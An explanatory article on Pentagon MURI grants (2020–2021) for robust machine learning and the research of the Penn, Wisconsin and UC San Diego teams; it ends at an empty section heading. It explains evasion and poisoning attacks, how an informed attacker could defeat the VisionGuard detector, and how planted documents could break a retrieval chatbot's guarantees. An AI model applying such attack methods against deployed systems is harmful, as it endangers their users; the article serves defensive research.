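# Pentagon MURI grants on adversarial and robust machine learning

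## What did the Pentagon ask universities to solve, and whom did it fund?

Since 1985, the US Department of Defense has funded basic research by university teams through its Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI). The grants usually last up to five years and cover fields from oceanography to quantum physics. In 2020 and 2021, the Army Research Office (ARO), which handles the Army's share of the programme, awarded MURI grants to three teams working on machine learning that withstands deliberate attack. Insup Lee of the University of Pennsylvania led one, Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin–Madison another, and Farinaz Koushanfar of the University of California San Diego the third.

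Machine learning systems learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They sort photographs, help steer drones and flag malicious software. Someone who understands how such a system works can often make it fail with a change that a human would never notice. Engineers have partial remedies, but the Army wanted methods that come with guarantees. In two successive years, it proposed two quite different ideas of where those guarantees might come from.

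### How a MURI works

ARO, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research run the programme. Every year their staff write a list of topics, with about a page on each describing a scientific problem, what a solution would look like and how much a team may spend. The list that the Department of Defense (2019) issued for fiscal 2020 had 26 topics. Topic 11 concerned attacks on machine learning, and others included axion electrodynamics and harvesting oxygen from the ocean.

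Teams usually begin with a short white paper. The official in charge of the topic, the "topic chief", tells them informally whether a full proposal is worth writing and sometimes suggests that they find other partners. Full proposals are due in September, and the offices aim to choose by February. The three offices received 365 proposals for fiscal 2020 and made 26 awards, according to the U.S. Army's *Army awards grants to eight universities to tackle modernization challenges* (2020). A year later they received 298 and made 25, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Fiscal Year 2021 University Research Funding Awards* (2021).

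Under the rules for both years, a standard award has a three-year base period and a two-year option, though officials tend to describe these awards as five-year grants. Funding also depends on satisfactory progress and on what Congress appropriates.

Only US universities may receive MURI funds. Companies, defence laboratories and foreign institutions may join the research but need other funding, so the three Australian universities on the Wisconsin team had to be paid from a separate source. The work must also be basic research, which the department defines as study "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". The Department of Defense (2024) restated in a later call that, under a policy set out in a 2010 memorandum, researchers may publish unclassified fundamental research unless a law, regulation or executive order requires otherwise. MURI projects therefore usually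 produce published papers rather than equipment.

### Attack and defence, with some arithmetic

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Lerner (2020), in *Penn Engineering and CHOP Researchers Receive $6 Million Grant*, gives the example of altering a speed-limit sign just enough that a self-driving car no longer recognises it.

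Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output, even in a model as simple as a linear classifier. This model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and outputs "yes" if the score is above zero and "no" if it is below. Suppose the inputs are the 10,000 pixels of a 100-by-100 image, with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can lower each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raise each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0, so any "yes" with a score below 1.0 becomes a "no".

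On the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file, 0.01 is about two and a half steps, a change few viewers would see. Random noise of the same size does almost no harm, because its effects on the score mostly cancel. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, with equal odds, the score typically moves by about 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. Deep neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI, are not linear, but over short distances they are often close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

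This kind of attack, which targets the inputs of a finished model, is called an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data the model learns from, for instance by slipping mislabelled files into a collection of malware samples, so the finished model is flawed from the start.

The main practical defence against evasion is adversarial training: training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. Ordinary training looks for model settings, written θ, that make the average error small. Adversarial training looks for settings that make the average worst-case error small:

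min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, δ is the attacker's change to the input, and ε is the limit on its size. The loss L measures how wrong the model is, and E is the average over the data. In the inner maximum, the attacker chooses the most damaging change to each example. In the outer minimum, the defender adjusts the model in response.

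The inner maximum for the linear classifier is simple enough to calculate by hand. The worst change shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.01 × 100, or 1.0 again. For a large deep network, computing the maximum exactly is usually infeasible, so programmers approximate it with a few steps of search on every training example. This slows training, and a model that resists the attacks found by the search may still fail against others. Careful researchers therefore test a defence with adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of that defence.

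Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated size can alter a model's answer on a given input. For the linear classifier, changes of up to 0.01 per pixel can move the score by at most 1.0, so an input with a score of 1.3 is certified against them, while one with a score of 0.8 is not. Each certificate covers only one input and one kind of change, so a certificate for small pixel changes does not protect against an attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the sign.

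Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it processes in use, and it can occur without an attacker. For example, a vision system trained on daylight photographs may have to work at dusk. Distribution shift may also require different remedies from adversarial attacks, since only an attacker tailors each change to the model's weights.

### The 2020 call: learn like a child

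ARO gave equal weight to attacks and distribution shift in Topic 11 of the fiscal 2020 call, "Adaptive and Adversarial Machine Learning". Its staff wrote that tiny changes to inputs or training data easily defeat learning systems, and that the same systems fail badly in conditions they weren't trained for. The staff were thinking of autonomous cars, drones, banking and intelligence analysis.

ARO called collecting more data, the obvious remedy, a "knee-jerk reaction" and, for the military, a "non-starter". It did not explain why, but a likely reason is that an army cannot photograph and label an enemy's equipment in every kind of weather before a war begins, and a capable opponent will look for situations the data doesn't cover.

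So ARO pointed to humans, who can cope with low light, misspelled words, broken grammar and unfamiliar situations because they use context and meaning as well as memory. Neuroscientists' models of attention and vision suggest that both goals and raw sensory signals shape perception. ARO thought that a learning system built along those lines might match human performance on corrupted or incomplete input. It asked for teams that could adapt theories of common-sense reasoning and of learning in childhood, which it chose because "adults are too complicated".

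For guarantees, ARO wanted mathematical frameworks for building systems "with predictable properties and performance bounds", whatever the application. It let applicants choose the properties, the bounds and the strength of the attacker. It also asked for searches guided by counterexamples (cases in which a system breaks its specification), bounds on the behaviour of several learners working together, experiments, and software tools for quickly putting theory into practice.

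ARO's reasoning has a gap, because the human strengths it lists mostly protect against accidental errors. In the linear example, accidental noise moved the score by 0.01 and a deliberate attack moved it by 1.0, so children's ability to read past a misspelled word is weak evidence about how a childlike learner would fare against an attacker who has studied its weights. ARO's approach was uncertain but not foolish, since a system that identifies a stop sign by its shape, lettering and place at a junction gives an attacker more to fake than one that relies on a pattern of pixels. To support the approach, ARO cited recent work in control theory, machine learning and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that software meets a specification), but only in general terms.

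### The 2021 call: defend the network, people included

In the next year's call, the Department of Defense (2020) applied the problem to computer security. Topic 12 was titled "Cyber Autonomy through Robust Learning and Effective Human/Bot Teaming", where a bot is a program that does part of an analyst's job. ARO expected autonomous systems to carry out many cyber tasks within ten years. It was encouraged by Mayhem, a system that found and patched vulnerabilities in itself during a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. But the office worried about the period after deployment, because engineers test and verify a system before releasing it but have few methods to limit the damage or restore the system once an attacker has got in.

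ARO described the problems with machine learning in more technical terms this time. Learning from data does not guarantee correctness or security. The usual statistical assumption, that training data and later data come from the same unchanging source, often fails in the real world. When data have very many dimensions, training leaves unexplored regions that an adversary can search for. The office saw promise in combining robust statistics, whose methods tolerate some bad data, with robust optimisation, which optimises for the worst case. The min-max formula above is an example of robust optimisation.

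ARO also made two requests that were not in Topic 11. The first was for "anti-fragility", meaning that a system should use its failures to improve. ARO compared this to financial markets that survive a crash. The second was for a science of teams that combine people and machines. Machines process data faster and at larger scale, while people are better at complex decisions in shifting contexts, and they fail in different ways. ARO therefore wanted them to share a "mental model" of who does what and who is in command at any given time.

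ARO therefore asked for much broader guarantees than Topic 11 had. It wanted learning methods with proofs of correctness, mathematical measures of robustness and trust, and ways to verify people and programs working together, even against attackers who deceive both. The goal was "mission assurance", which concerns whether the job gets done and not just whether a classifier gives the right answer. That is harder to turn into a theorem, because there is no formula for how a tired analyst will behave.

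Both topics had the same spending limit, an average of $1.25 million a year for five years, or $6.25 million in all. Topic 11 allowed a team up to six funded faculty members and Topic 12 up to eight.

### Three teams

Topic 11 went to a single team. The Department of Defense's *FY2020 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* award list gives the title of Lee's project as "Robust Concept Learning and Lifelong Adaptation against Adversarial Attacks" and names the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia as Penn's only partner. Lee directs Penn's PRECISE Center, which works on the safety and security of computer-controlled physical systems such as cars. Lerner listed the other members from computer science as Osbert Bastani, Kostas Daniilidis, Eric Eaton, Dan Roth and James Weimer. ARO had asked for childhood learning, and the seventh member, Julia Parish-Morris, specializes in it.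 She came from psychiatry at the hospital and studies how children develop language and an understanding of other people's minds.

Topic 12 led to two awards. Jha's team won the first, for "Cohesive and Robust Human-Bot Cybersecurity Teams". *Army awards grants to seven academic teams* (Bistreich-Wolfe, 2021) announced it in February 2021 as one of seven Army awards. The Army already had ties to the group because people who later joined it had helped organise a 2017 Army workshop on adversarial learning.

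The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Building better human-bot cybersecurity teams* lists the full team. The Wisconsin members were Jha, who works on security and formal methods; Xiaojin Zhu, who studies machine learning; and Timothy Rogers, a psychologist. Lujo Bauer, Matt Fredrikson and Cleotilde Gonzalez joined from Carnegie Mellon, Kamalika Chaudhuri from UC San Diego, and Patrick McDaniel and three colleagues from Penn State. Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne led the Australian group, which also included Macquarie University and the University of Newcastle.

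The team's plan started with bots that could explain how they reached a verdict in analysts' own vocabulary, which might lead analysts to trust them and save some effort. The team also meant to develop robust learning for the data that security staff handle, such as malware and network logs, arguing that earlier work had concentrated on images and audio. Its psychologists would study how analysts weigh evidence and what they believe about their bots.

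After the main fiscal 2021 round, the Department of Defense gave another $10 million to four more teams from the same competition, according to its *DoD Announces Additional Fiscal Year 2021 University Research Funding Awards*. One was Koushanfar's team, for AutoCoMBOT, short for "Autonomy in Cyberspace through robot learning and Man-BOT Teaming". UC Santa Barbara (2021) named three universities on the project: San Diego, Northeastern and Santa Barbara, where Young Ji Kim was to lead the work on human-bot teams. The department's *FY2021 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* list of the extra awards appears to add a fourth, the University of Michigan. San Diego is part of both Topic 12 projects, as leader of AutoCoMBOT and, through Chaudhuri, as a partner of Wisconsin.

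| Project | Leader and institutions | Sponsor and topic | Dates | Announced US money | Ceiling in the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Concept Learning and Lifelong Adaptation against Adversarial Attacks | Insup Lee; University of Pennsylvania, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia | ARO, fiscal 2020, Topic 11 | Announced 2020; five years | $6 million | $1.25 million a year for five years |
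| Cohesive and Robust Human-Bot Cybersecurity Teams | Somesh Jha; Wisconsin–Madison, Carnegie Mellon, UC San Diego, Penn State; in Australia, Melbourne, Macquarie, Newcastle | ARO, fiscal 2021, Topic 12 | Announced 2021; three years, with an option for two more | $1.25 million a year | $1.25 million a year for five years |
| AutoCoMBOT | Farinaz Koushanfar; UC San Diego, Northeastern, UC Santa Barbara and apparently Michigan | ARO, fiscal 2021, Topic 12 (additional award) | 2021–2024 | $2.5 million, or $3.75 million after a favourable review | $1.25 million a year for five years |

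### What the money amounts to

Penn's $6 million is just below the ceiling. The Wisconsin figure comes from ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, which reported that each Army team in the main 2021 round would get $1.25 million a year for three years. The total would be $3.75 million for the base period, or $6.25 million if the Army exercised the full option. UC San Diego's *Computer Science Professor Will Help Defend Human-Bot Teams Against Adversaries* (2021) puts Chaudhuri's part at $750,000.

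AutoCoMBOT's $2.5 million is a quarter of the extra $10 million. A review in the second year would determine whether the total rose to $3.75 million, the maximum rate for three years. UC Santa Barbara expected to receive $325,000 of the $2.5 million, or $485,000 if the total rose to $3.75 million.

The three awards total at most $16 million. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2020 University Research Funding Awards* lists $185 million for the 26 teams of the 2020 round, and the department gave $189 million in 2021, including the extra awards. Research on attacks on machine learning therefore received at most about 4 percent of MURI funding in those two years.

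These amounts exclude Australian funding. Both calls invited Australian universities to take part, with the expectation that their own government would pay. A note to the Department of Defense's list of the main awards, *FY2021 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)*, confirms that the Australian partners receive no US MURI funds. Wisconsin's Australian partner had funding from the Australian government under a matching scheme, AUSMURI, while Penn had no Australian partner.

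### Related awards, and what came later

In fiscal 2021 the Navy also funded two projects on robustness that did not involve an attacker. Jitendra Malik's project is on computer vision that learns to understand scenes as collections of objects, with a design modelled on the brain's visual pathways. Mario Sznaier's CLEVR-AI combines control theory with machine learning and aims to produce AI whose behaviour engineers can verify.

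Judging by project titles, later rounds moved away from the subject. No title in the Department of Defense's *FY2023 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* list or its *FY2024 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* list mentions attacks on learning systems. The closest projects are on related problems: in 2023 ARO funded Pulkit Agrawal's project at MIT on "universal generalization", which sounds close to distribution shift, and in 2024 the Navy funded David Held's at Carnegie Mellon on how autonomous systems overcome unexpected failures. Fiscal 2022 is harder to judge because the totals UC San Diego (2022) reported, 28 awards worth $195 million, don't show what the projects studied.

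Robustness then returned to the calls in a different form. The fiscal 2025 list included a Navy topic on the safety of intelligent autonomous systems under dynamic conditions. For fiscal 2026, the Department of Defense (2025) added a Navy topic on evaluating and monitoring large generative models such as ChatGPT, with up to $1.5 million a year for five years. The Navy wanted quick, rigorous tests for any trained model, and continuous monitoring that could detect possible tampering. It defined robustness as giving consistent answers, for instance when the wording of a prompt varies. This is a less demanding standard than the worst case in the min-max formula, since a user who rephrases a question is usually not trying to make the model fail.

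## What did the University of Pennsylvania team build, and what does it guarantee?

Lee's team set out to make machines learn reusable concepts as young children do, but it mostly produced statistical tools for limiting, flagging or correcting a model's errors. Some of these tools come with proofs about how often a system errs on average, over inputs like those its engineers have sampled. These proofs don't cover inputs that an attacker chooses because the system gets them wrong.

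In their proposal, *Robust Concept Learning and Lifelong Adaptation Against Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Bastani and colleagues contrasted children with image classifiers that learn from millions of labelled pictures. Children constantly form and test ideas about the world, build new concepts on old ones, and quickly decide whom to trust. The team planned three lines of research: learning concepts that withstand attack, adapting to changing surroundings, and verifying a system before use and monitoring it afterwards. They planned to use robots in place of military systems in the evaluations.

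The proposal used "adversarial" broadly, to cover image tampering but also dust on a camera lens, a rotated picture and the change from day to night. This was reasonable, since the Army's call had also mixed attacks with distribution shift, but it means that some of the project's results on "adversarial" inputs don't involve an attacker.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Project Overview & Accomplishments* reports that the project has concluded and lists dozens of results. Four of the papers behind these results acknowledge the same Army grant, W911NF-20-1-0080, which is evidently the MURI award, and three of the four also name other sponsors.

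### Prediction sets

A classifier normally gives one answer, with a confidence score that is often too high. A prediction set is a list of answers, built to contain the right one with a stated probability. Park, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, gave a recipe for building such sets around any trained network:

1. Take a classifier that scores every possible label for each input.
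2. Set aside some labelled examples that the classifier has not seen, called the calibration set.
3. Choose a threshold, and put every label that scores at least that much into the prediction set. A low threshold gives long lists that rarely miss the right label, and a high one gives short lists that miss it more often.
4. Raise the threshold as far as possible while the lists miss the right label on no more than k calibration examples.

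The number k depends on the error rate ε that the user will tolerate, the risk δ of being wrong about that rate, and the number n of calibration examples. It is the largest whole number for which

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ < δ

The sum is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n independent examples if the true error rate were exactly ε.

In the simplest case, the lists make no errors on the calibration set, and the condition becomes (1 − ε)ⁿ < δ. If the true error rate were 5 percent, the chance of seeing no errors in 90 calibration examples would be 0.95⁹⁰, or about 0.0099, and a higher error rate would make that chance smaller. So an engineer who sees no errors in 90 examples can say with 99 percent confidence that the error rate is below 5 percent. To allow one error at the same confidence, the engineer needs 130 examples.

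The calculation still works when the engineer chooses the threshold after looking at the data, which would normally make it invalid. Raising the threshold only removes labels, so it can't lower the error rate. The engineer therefore has to rule out just one threshold, the point at which the error rate reaches 5 percent.

Statisticians call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. In the example, "approximately" refers to the 5 percent and "probably" to the 99 percent.

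Unlike certified robustness, a PAC guarantee covers a population of inputs rather than any single input, so an attacker who finds one photograph among the failing 5 percent can submit it repeatedly. Park and colleagues stated that they were not considering adversarial examples. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the Air Force and DARPA funded this work, but not through a MURI grant.

### When the inputs change

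The recipe assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) relaxes that assumption to allow for covariate shift, a form of distribution shift in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input does not. The MURI award, the Air Force, DARPA and NSF supported the work.

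The team thinned out the calibration set until it resembled the new conditions. Suppose a car maker has 900 calibration photographs, half taken by day and half by night, but the car will do 90 percent of its driving at night. Night scenes are then 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as common in use as in the calibration set, and day scenes are 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 times as common. The maker divides both ratios by the larger one to get the chance of keeping each photograph. All 450 night photographs stay, along with about one in nine of the day photographs, or about 50. About 90 percent of the remaining photographs were taken at night, so the original recipe works on them.

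In practice the weights are unknown, so Park and colleagues estimated them. They trained a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, sorted the inputs into ten bins by its output, and calculated a range of plausible weights for each bin. They then assumed the worst within those ranges, giving the highest weight to examples that the lists got wrong and the lowest to those they got right. The method requires unlabeled inputs from the new conditions and assumes that the two populations vary smoothly within each bin. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that some such assumption is unavoidable, because sets with a PAC guarantee are uninformative when the shift is completely unknown.

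The experiments set a maximum error rate of 10 percent:

| New conditions | Possible labels | Ordinary sets: error rate, average size | Corrected sets: error rate, average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 345 | 14.2%, 13.1 labels | 7.8%, 40.3 labels |
| Infographics | 345 | 36.3%, 36.4 labels | 7.8%, 216.4 labels |
| Photographs with noise, blur and similar damage | 1,000 | 12.7%, 9.3 labels | 6.1%, 35.8 labels |
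| Deliberately attacked photographs | 1,000 | 9.0%, 5.5 labels | 4.9%, 13.9 labels |

The corrected sets always stayed within the limit, but sometimes they had to be very large to do so. A set of 216 labels out of 345 probably contains the right one, but it is too broad to be much use.

Only the test on attacked photographs involves an adversary. The attack made the original network wrong on 99.97 percent of them. Before building any prediction sets, Park and colleagues retrained the network using unlabelled attacked images, which cut its error rate to 28.05 percent. The ordinary sets then also met the 10 percent limit, with shorter lists, so most of the improvement probably came from retraining. The attack was also not adaptive. The researchers generated the attacked images against the original network and used a supply of them to train the defence. A real attacker could then attack the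 retrained network and its prediction sets.

### Transformed Risk Minimization

Engineers often train image classifiers on altered copies of their pictures, such as tilted or mirrored ones, to make them more robust. They usually pick the alterations by hand, and a poor choice harms the classifier, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. *Learning Augmentation Distributions using Transformed Risk Minimization* (Chatzipantazis et al., 2021) proposes learning the alterations from the data instead. The MURI award, NSF and the Office of Naval Research funded the work.

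Transformed Risk Minimization (TRM) looks for a model h and a recipe for altering images Q that together make the average error small:

min over h and Q of E [ E over g drawn from Q of L(h(g(x)), y) ]

Here g is a single transformation, such as a rotation by 12 degrees, and Q gives the probability of each one. The team's algorithm, SCALE, starts with seven types of transformation: rotation, horizontal stretching, vertical stretching, shearing, half-turns, mirroring and cropping. Each has an adjustable probability of use, and the first four also have an adjustable maximum strength. In every round of training, SCALE draws random transformations, applies them to the images, measures the loss, and adjusts the model, the probabilities and the maximum strengths together to reduce the loss.

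This process would end up leaving every picture unchanged, because unaltered pictures are the easiest to fit. So Chatzipantazis and colleagues added a penalty that shrinks as transformations become more frequent and stronger. They derived it from PAC-Bayes theory, which provides bounds on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data.

On ordinary handwritten digits, SCALE selected rotations of up to 0.31 radians, about 18 degrees, and dropped mirroring and half-turns. On a set of digits rotated to all angles, it learned to use rotations of every angle and reached 99.1 percent accuracy, compared with 98.9 percent for an earlier method, Augerino. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, SCALE raised accuracy to 82.7 percent, from 73.1 percent when the images were not altered. TrivialAugment, a simpler method that needs no tuning, did slightly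 better at 83.1 percent.

The main theorem covers data with a hidden symmetry, meaning that certain transformations leave the distribution unchanged. If the menu includes those transformations and the family of models is rich enough, the best TRM solution is as accurate as the best ordinary one. Under somewhat stronger conditions, one of the best solutions gives the same answer when those transformations are applied to an image. A second theorem limits the error on new data, but the team acknowledges that the limit may be too loose to be informative for deep networks.

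TRM is nearly the opposite of adversarial training, because the defender chooses the transformations to make the average loss small. A model can therefore do well overall and still fail at one angle. When training produces a model that ignores rotation, as it did with the rotated digits, an attacker gains little by rotating the image but can still alter its pixels. In its summary, the University of Pennsylvania credits this line of work with "strong invariance to geometric adversaries". The paper's main experiments measure accuracy and the reliability of confidence scores, with no adversary choosing the transformations.

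### VisionGuard

VisionGuard, unlike TRM, is a defence against deliberate attacks. Saving an ordinary photograph as a high-quality JPEG seldom changes a classifier's answer, but doing the same to an attacked one often does. The system described in *VisionGuard* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) therefore runs the classifier on both the original image and a compressed copy. It compares the probabilities the classifier gives the labels each time, and raises an alarm if the two sets differ by more than a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using examples of clean and attacked images.

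The researchers scored the detector on a scale where 50 percent is no better than guessing and 100 percent is perfect. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, VisionGuard scored between 94.5 and 98.7 percent against a standard attack that changes the image over many small steps. Against the slower Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for very small changes, it scored between 85.6 and 97.9 percent. It did worse on tiny images of handwritten digits, with scores as low as 57.1 percent against the simplest attack. Each ImageNet check took about 0.08 seconds. VisionGuard could barely tell clean images from images with random noise, which is a good sign because a detector shouldn't flag harmless disturbances such as dust on a lens.

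No theorem supports these measurements, and the attackers did not know about the detector. Kantaros and colleagues put informed attackers outside the paper's scope but explained how one might succeed, by adding the detector's score to the quantity that the attack minimises. To counter this, they suggested choosing the compression level or filter at random for each image. This seemed to work in a preliminary test, where the detection score fell by only 2 to 5 percent. But the attacker in that test used a wrong value of the detector's score. An attacker who prepared for the whole range of possible transformations would have been a harder test.

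Kantaros and colleagues also pointed out that the Carlini–Wagner attack takes more than 16 seconds per image, which is too slow to use against a moving car. Computation time matters less for physical attacks, such as a sticker on a road sign, because they can be prepared in advance. The original paper left physical attacks for future work, and *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023) extended VisionGuard to them by using a sequence of images instead of a single one.

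The university lists VisionGuard among the project's results, but the 2020 paper credits only DARPA, so it does not count as MURI-funded work.

### SuperStAR

In *DC4L*, Lin, Jang and colleagues (2023) present SuperStAR, a system designed to repair images before they reach a classifier. It is meant for damage that persists from one video frame to the next, such as falling snow. The MURI award is the only funding the team acknowledges.

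SuperStAR summarises a batch of images with three numbers, for average brightness, spread of brightness and disorder. A simple classifier uses these to predict whether correction is likely to help. If so, a small neural network picks one of eight actions: four ways of removing noise, three ways of adjusting contrast, or doing nothing. SuperStAR applies the action and measures how far the batch still is from a set of clean images. It repeats this up to five times, stopping early if the distance has fallen enough or is no longer falling. Lin and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, which rewards good sequences of actions. They used random noise and brightening as stand-ins for other kinds of damage, hoping that the skill would carry over.

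In its summary, the university says SuperStAR "recovered 14.21% accuracy". That figure is in percentage points and is the best single result. It came on images with shot noise, a speckling typical of low light, where SuperStAR raised an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy from 28.61 to 42.81 percent. The same classifier gets 74.52 percent on clean images. Classifiers already trained on altered images gained less, and one of the strongest went from 55.76 to 62.37 percent on the same noise.

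Performance on other kinds of damage was mixed. Of the 19 kinds in the benchmark, SuperStAR improved the ordinary classifier's accuracy on seven, lowered it slightly on three, including snow, and made no adjustment for the other nine, including every type of blur. The average gain across all 19 was about 2.8 points. It also made no adjustment for fog, although one of its own contrast adjustments would have raised another classifier's accuracy by about 4 points.

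Lin and colleagues prove that the error remaining after a repair is small if the repaired images are close enough to the original distribution. That distance is hard to calculate, so SuperStAR estimates a different one from simplified greyscale images. The theorem helps explain why the approach can work, but engineers cannot use it to guarantee a specific error rate.

This work does not address attackers, and Lin and colleagues distinguish their aim from that of adversarial training. A skilled attacker would undermine their premise by tailoring the damage to each image, and very small pixel changes might also leave SuperStAR's three summary numbers almost unchanged.

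### TRAQ

*TRAQ* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2023), funded by the MURI award, NSF and the South Korean government, applied prediction sets to chatbots that look up documents before answering. Such a system can fail by retrieving the wrong passage or by answering incorrectly from the right one, so TRAQ divides the permitted error between the two stages. It first builds a set of passages likely to include the right one. For each passage, it then generates 30 answers with the language model, groups those that mean the same thing, and keeps the groups that come up often enough. The final set combines the answers from all the passages.

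TRAQ guarantees that this set contains a correct answer at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90 percent. At targets of 80 and 90 percent, searching for the best way to divide the permitted error made the sets 16.2 percent smaller on average than those from a simpler version of TRAQ without the search. The sets can still contain many wrong answers. When asked who starred in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland, TRAQ returned the correct answer, James Mason, along with Lady Gaga, Danny Kaye, Sid Luft and Garland.

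The guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the calibration questions, that the right passage is among the top 20 retrieved, and that at least one of the 30 answers is correct. Li and colleagues tested TRAQ only on questions that met the last two conditions, so the results don't show how often it succeeds on questions in general. They did not test TRAQ against attacks, and someone who planted false documents in the collection could break all three assumptions.

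### Robots, and learning like a child

The project's robots took part in scavenger hunts that combined navigation, perception and control, according to the University of Pennsylvania. At a robotics conference in 2022, the team showed a robot that kept learning through disruptions and predicted which spaces were occupied even when something blocked its view. A second demonstration that year, "Sticky Mittens", came from a collaboration with Parish-Morris, the child-development specialist. It is named after Velcro mittens that let infants pick up toys before they can grasp them. In the robot version, an expert supplies templates for parts of a task, which makes the robot's exploration safer and more efficient. The summary gives no success rates for either demonstration.

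Sticky Mittens is the clearest example of child development shaping the project's work. The University of Pennsylvania's *Team & Tasks* lists a link to childhood for each thrust. For verification and monitoring, for example, the link is building trust by probing. The link is hard to see in the prediction sets, whose mathematics comes from much older statistics, including a 1934 method for estimating error rates. It is clearer in TRM, since the proposal described children as sensitive to what stays the same when a scene changes.

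The Army originally hoped that humanlike perception would also help against attackers. The methods in the project's summary that come closest to this idea emphasise shapes and relationships, for example by reducing images to black and white. The summary describes them as effective against both random and adversarial attacks, but gives no figures and does not specify whether the attackers knew about the defences.

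## What did the two cyber-defence teams learn about attacks on learning systems?

Unlike the Penn team, the Wisconsin-led team proved a guarantee for malware detectors that covers inputs chosen by an attacker. At one practical setting, changing up to about 130 bytes of a typical file cannot change how the detector classifies it. But the attacks that most often fool such detectors change thousands of bytes, and a method without a proven guarantee has done better against some of them.

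Two of the papers discussed here acknowledge Army grant W911NF-21-1-0317, evidently the Wisconsin team's MURI award. There is much less public information about the San Diego-led project, AutoCoMBOT.

### Programs are not pictures

The detectors in these papers read a program file as a string of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and label it malicious or benign without running it. Unlike changes to a photograph, which are meant to go unnoticed by people, changes to malware must keep the program working. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) points out that changing even one byte carelessly can break a program. The attacker therefore can't nudge every input slightly, as in the linear example, and instead looks for changes that preserve the program's behaviour, such as swapping an instruction for an equivalent one or adding bytes that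 never run.

The usual definition of a small change also doesn't suit program files. Certificates for images generally assume a fixed number of inputs, each of which can change slightly. Program files vary in length, and their bytes are codes, so changing 116 to 117 is not a smaller step than changing it to 9. Inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts every later byte by one place, so a position-by-position comparison would show differences almost everywhere.

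Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, therefore used edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into another. By that measure, the extra byte at the start is one edit.

False alarms also matter more here because a person often has to deal with them. Carnegie Mellon University describes the bots in security teams as filters that free analysts for higher-level work. Huang and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, or 5,000 per million harmless files. Lucas and colleagues used a stricter limit of 0.1 percent, or 1,000 per million.

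### A vote among damaged copies

RS-Del is a form of randomised smoothing, which replaces a classifier's single answer with a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. For images, the alteration is usually noise added to the pixels. Huang and colleagues deleted bytes instead:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the file. In each copy, delete every byte with probability p, independently of the others.
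2. Run a detector on each copy, having trained it on files damaged in the same way.
3. Take the majority answer.
4. Make another 4,000 copies and use them to get a cautious estimate of μ, the proportion of all possible copies that would receive that answer.
5. Calculate from μ and p how many edits the verdict can withstand.

To justify the calculation in the last step, suppose the majority calls a file malicious and an attacker then changes r of its bytes. Random deletion removes all r changed bytes from a proportion pʳ of the copies. The original file would have been just as likely to produce those copies.

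Before the attack, at most 1 − μ of the copies got a "benign" vote. In the worst case, all those votes fall among the clean copies, which leaves at least pʳ − (1 − μ) voting "malicious". Every copy that still contains a changed byte might now vote "benign", so the proof gives the attacker all of them. The proportion of "malicious" votes after the attack is therefore at least

μ − 1 + pʳ

The verdict stands while this is at least one half. The largest number of edits that the certificate covers, called the certified radius, is

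r* = ⌊ log(3/2 − μ) / log p ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down.

Insertions and deletions are easier to withstand than substitutions. If the attacker inserts r bytes, the copies that lose all of them look like copies of the original file, so at least μpʳ of the vote stays "malicious". If the attacker deletes r bytes, copies of the shortened file match the copies of the original that lost the same bytes, and the "malicious" share is at least 1 − (1 − μ)/pʳ. Both figures are at least as high as the one for r substitutions. Huang and colleagues prove that no mixture of r edits gives a lower guaranteed share than r substitutions, so the substitution formula covers every mixture.

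Suppose p = 0.995, so that each copy keeps about one byte in 200, and 98 percent of copies vote "malicious". After 100 changes, 60.6 percent of the copies (0.995¹⁰⁰) are still clean. Subtracting the 2 percent that may have voted "benign" leaves 58.6 percent, which is still a majority. This figure falls to 50.1 percent after 130 changes and 49.9 percent after 131, so the certified radius is 130 bytes. Even a unanimous vote would raise the radius only to 138, because fewer than half the copies are clean after 139 changes.

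The proof relies only on the detector's votes, so it works for any detector, even if the attacker knows everything about it and has unlimited computing power. In the experiments, each certificate held with 95 percent confidence, because the defender estimates μ from a random sample of copies. A certificate does not help against malware that the detector already misses.

### The size of the guarantee and its cost

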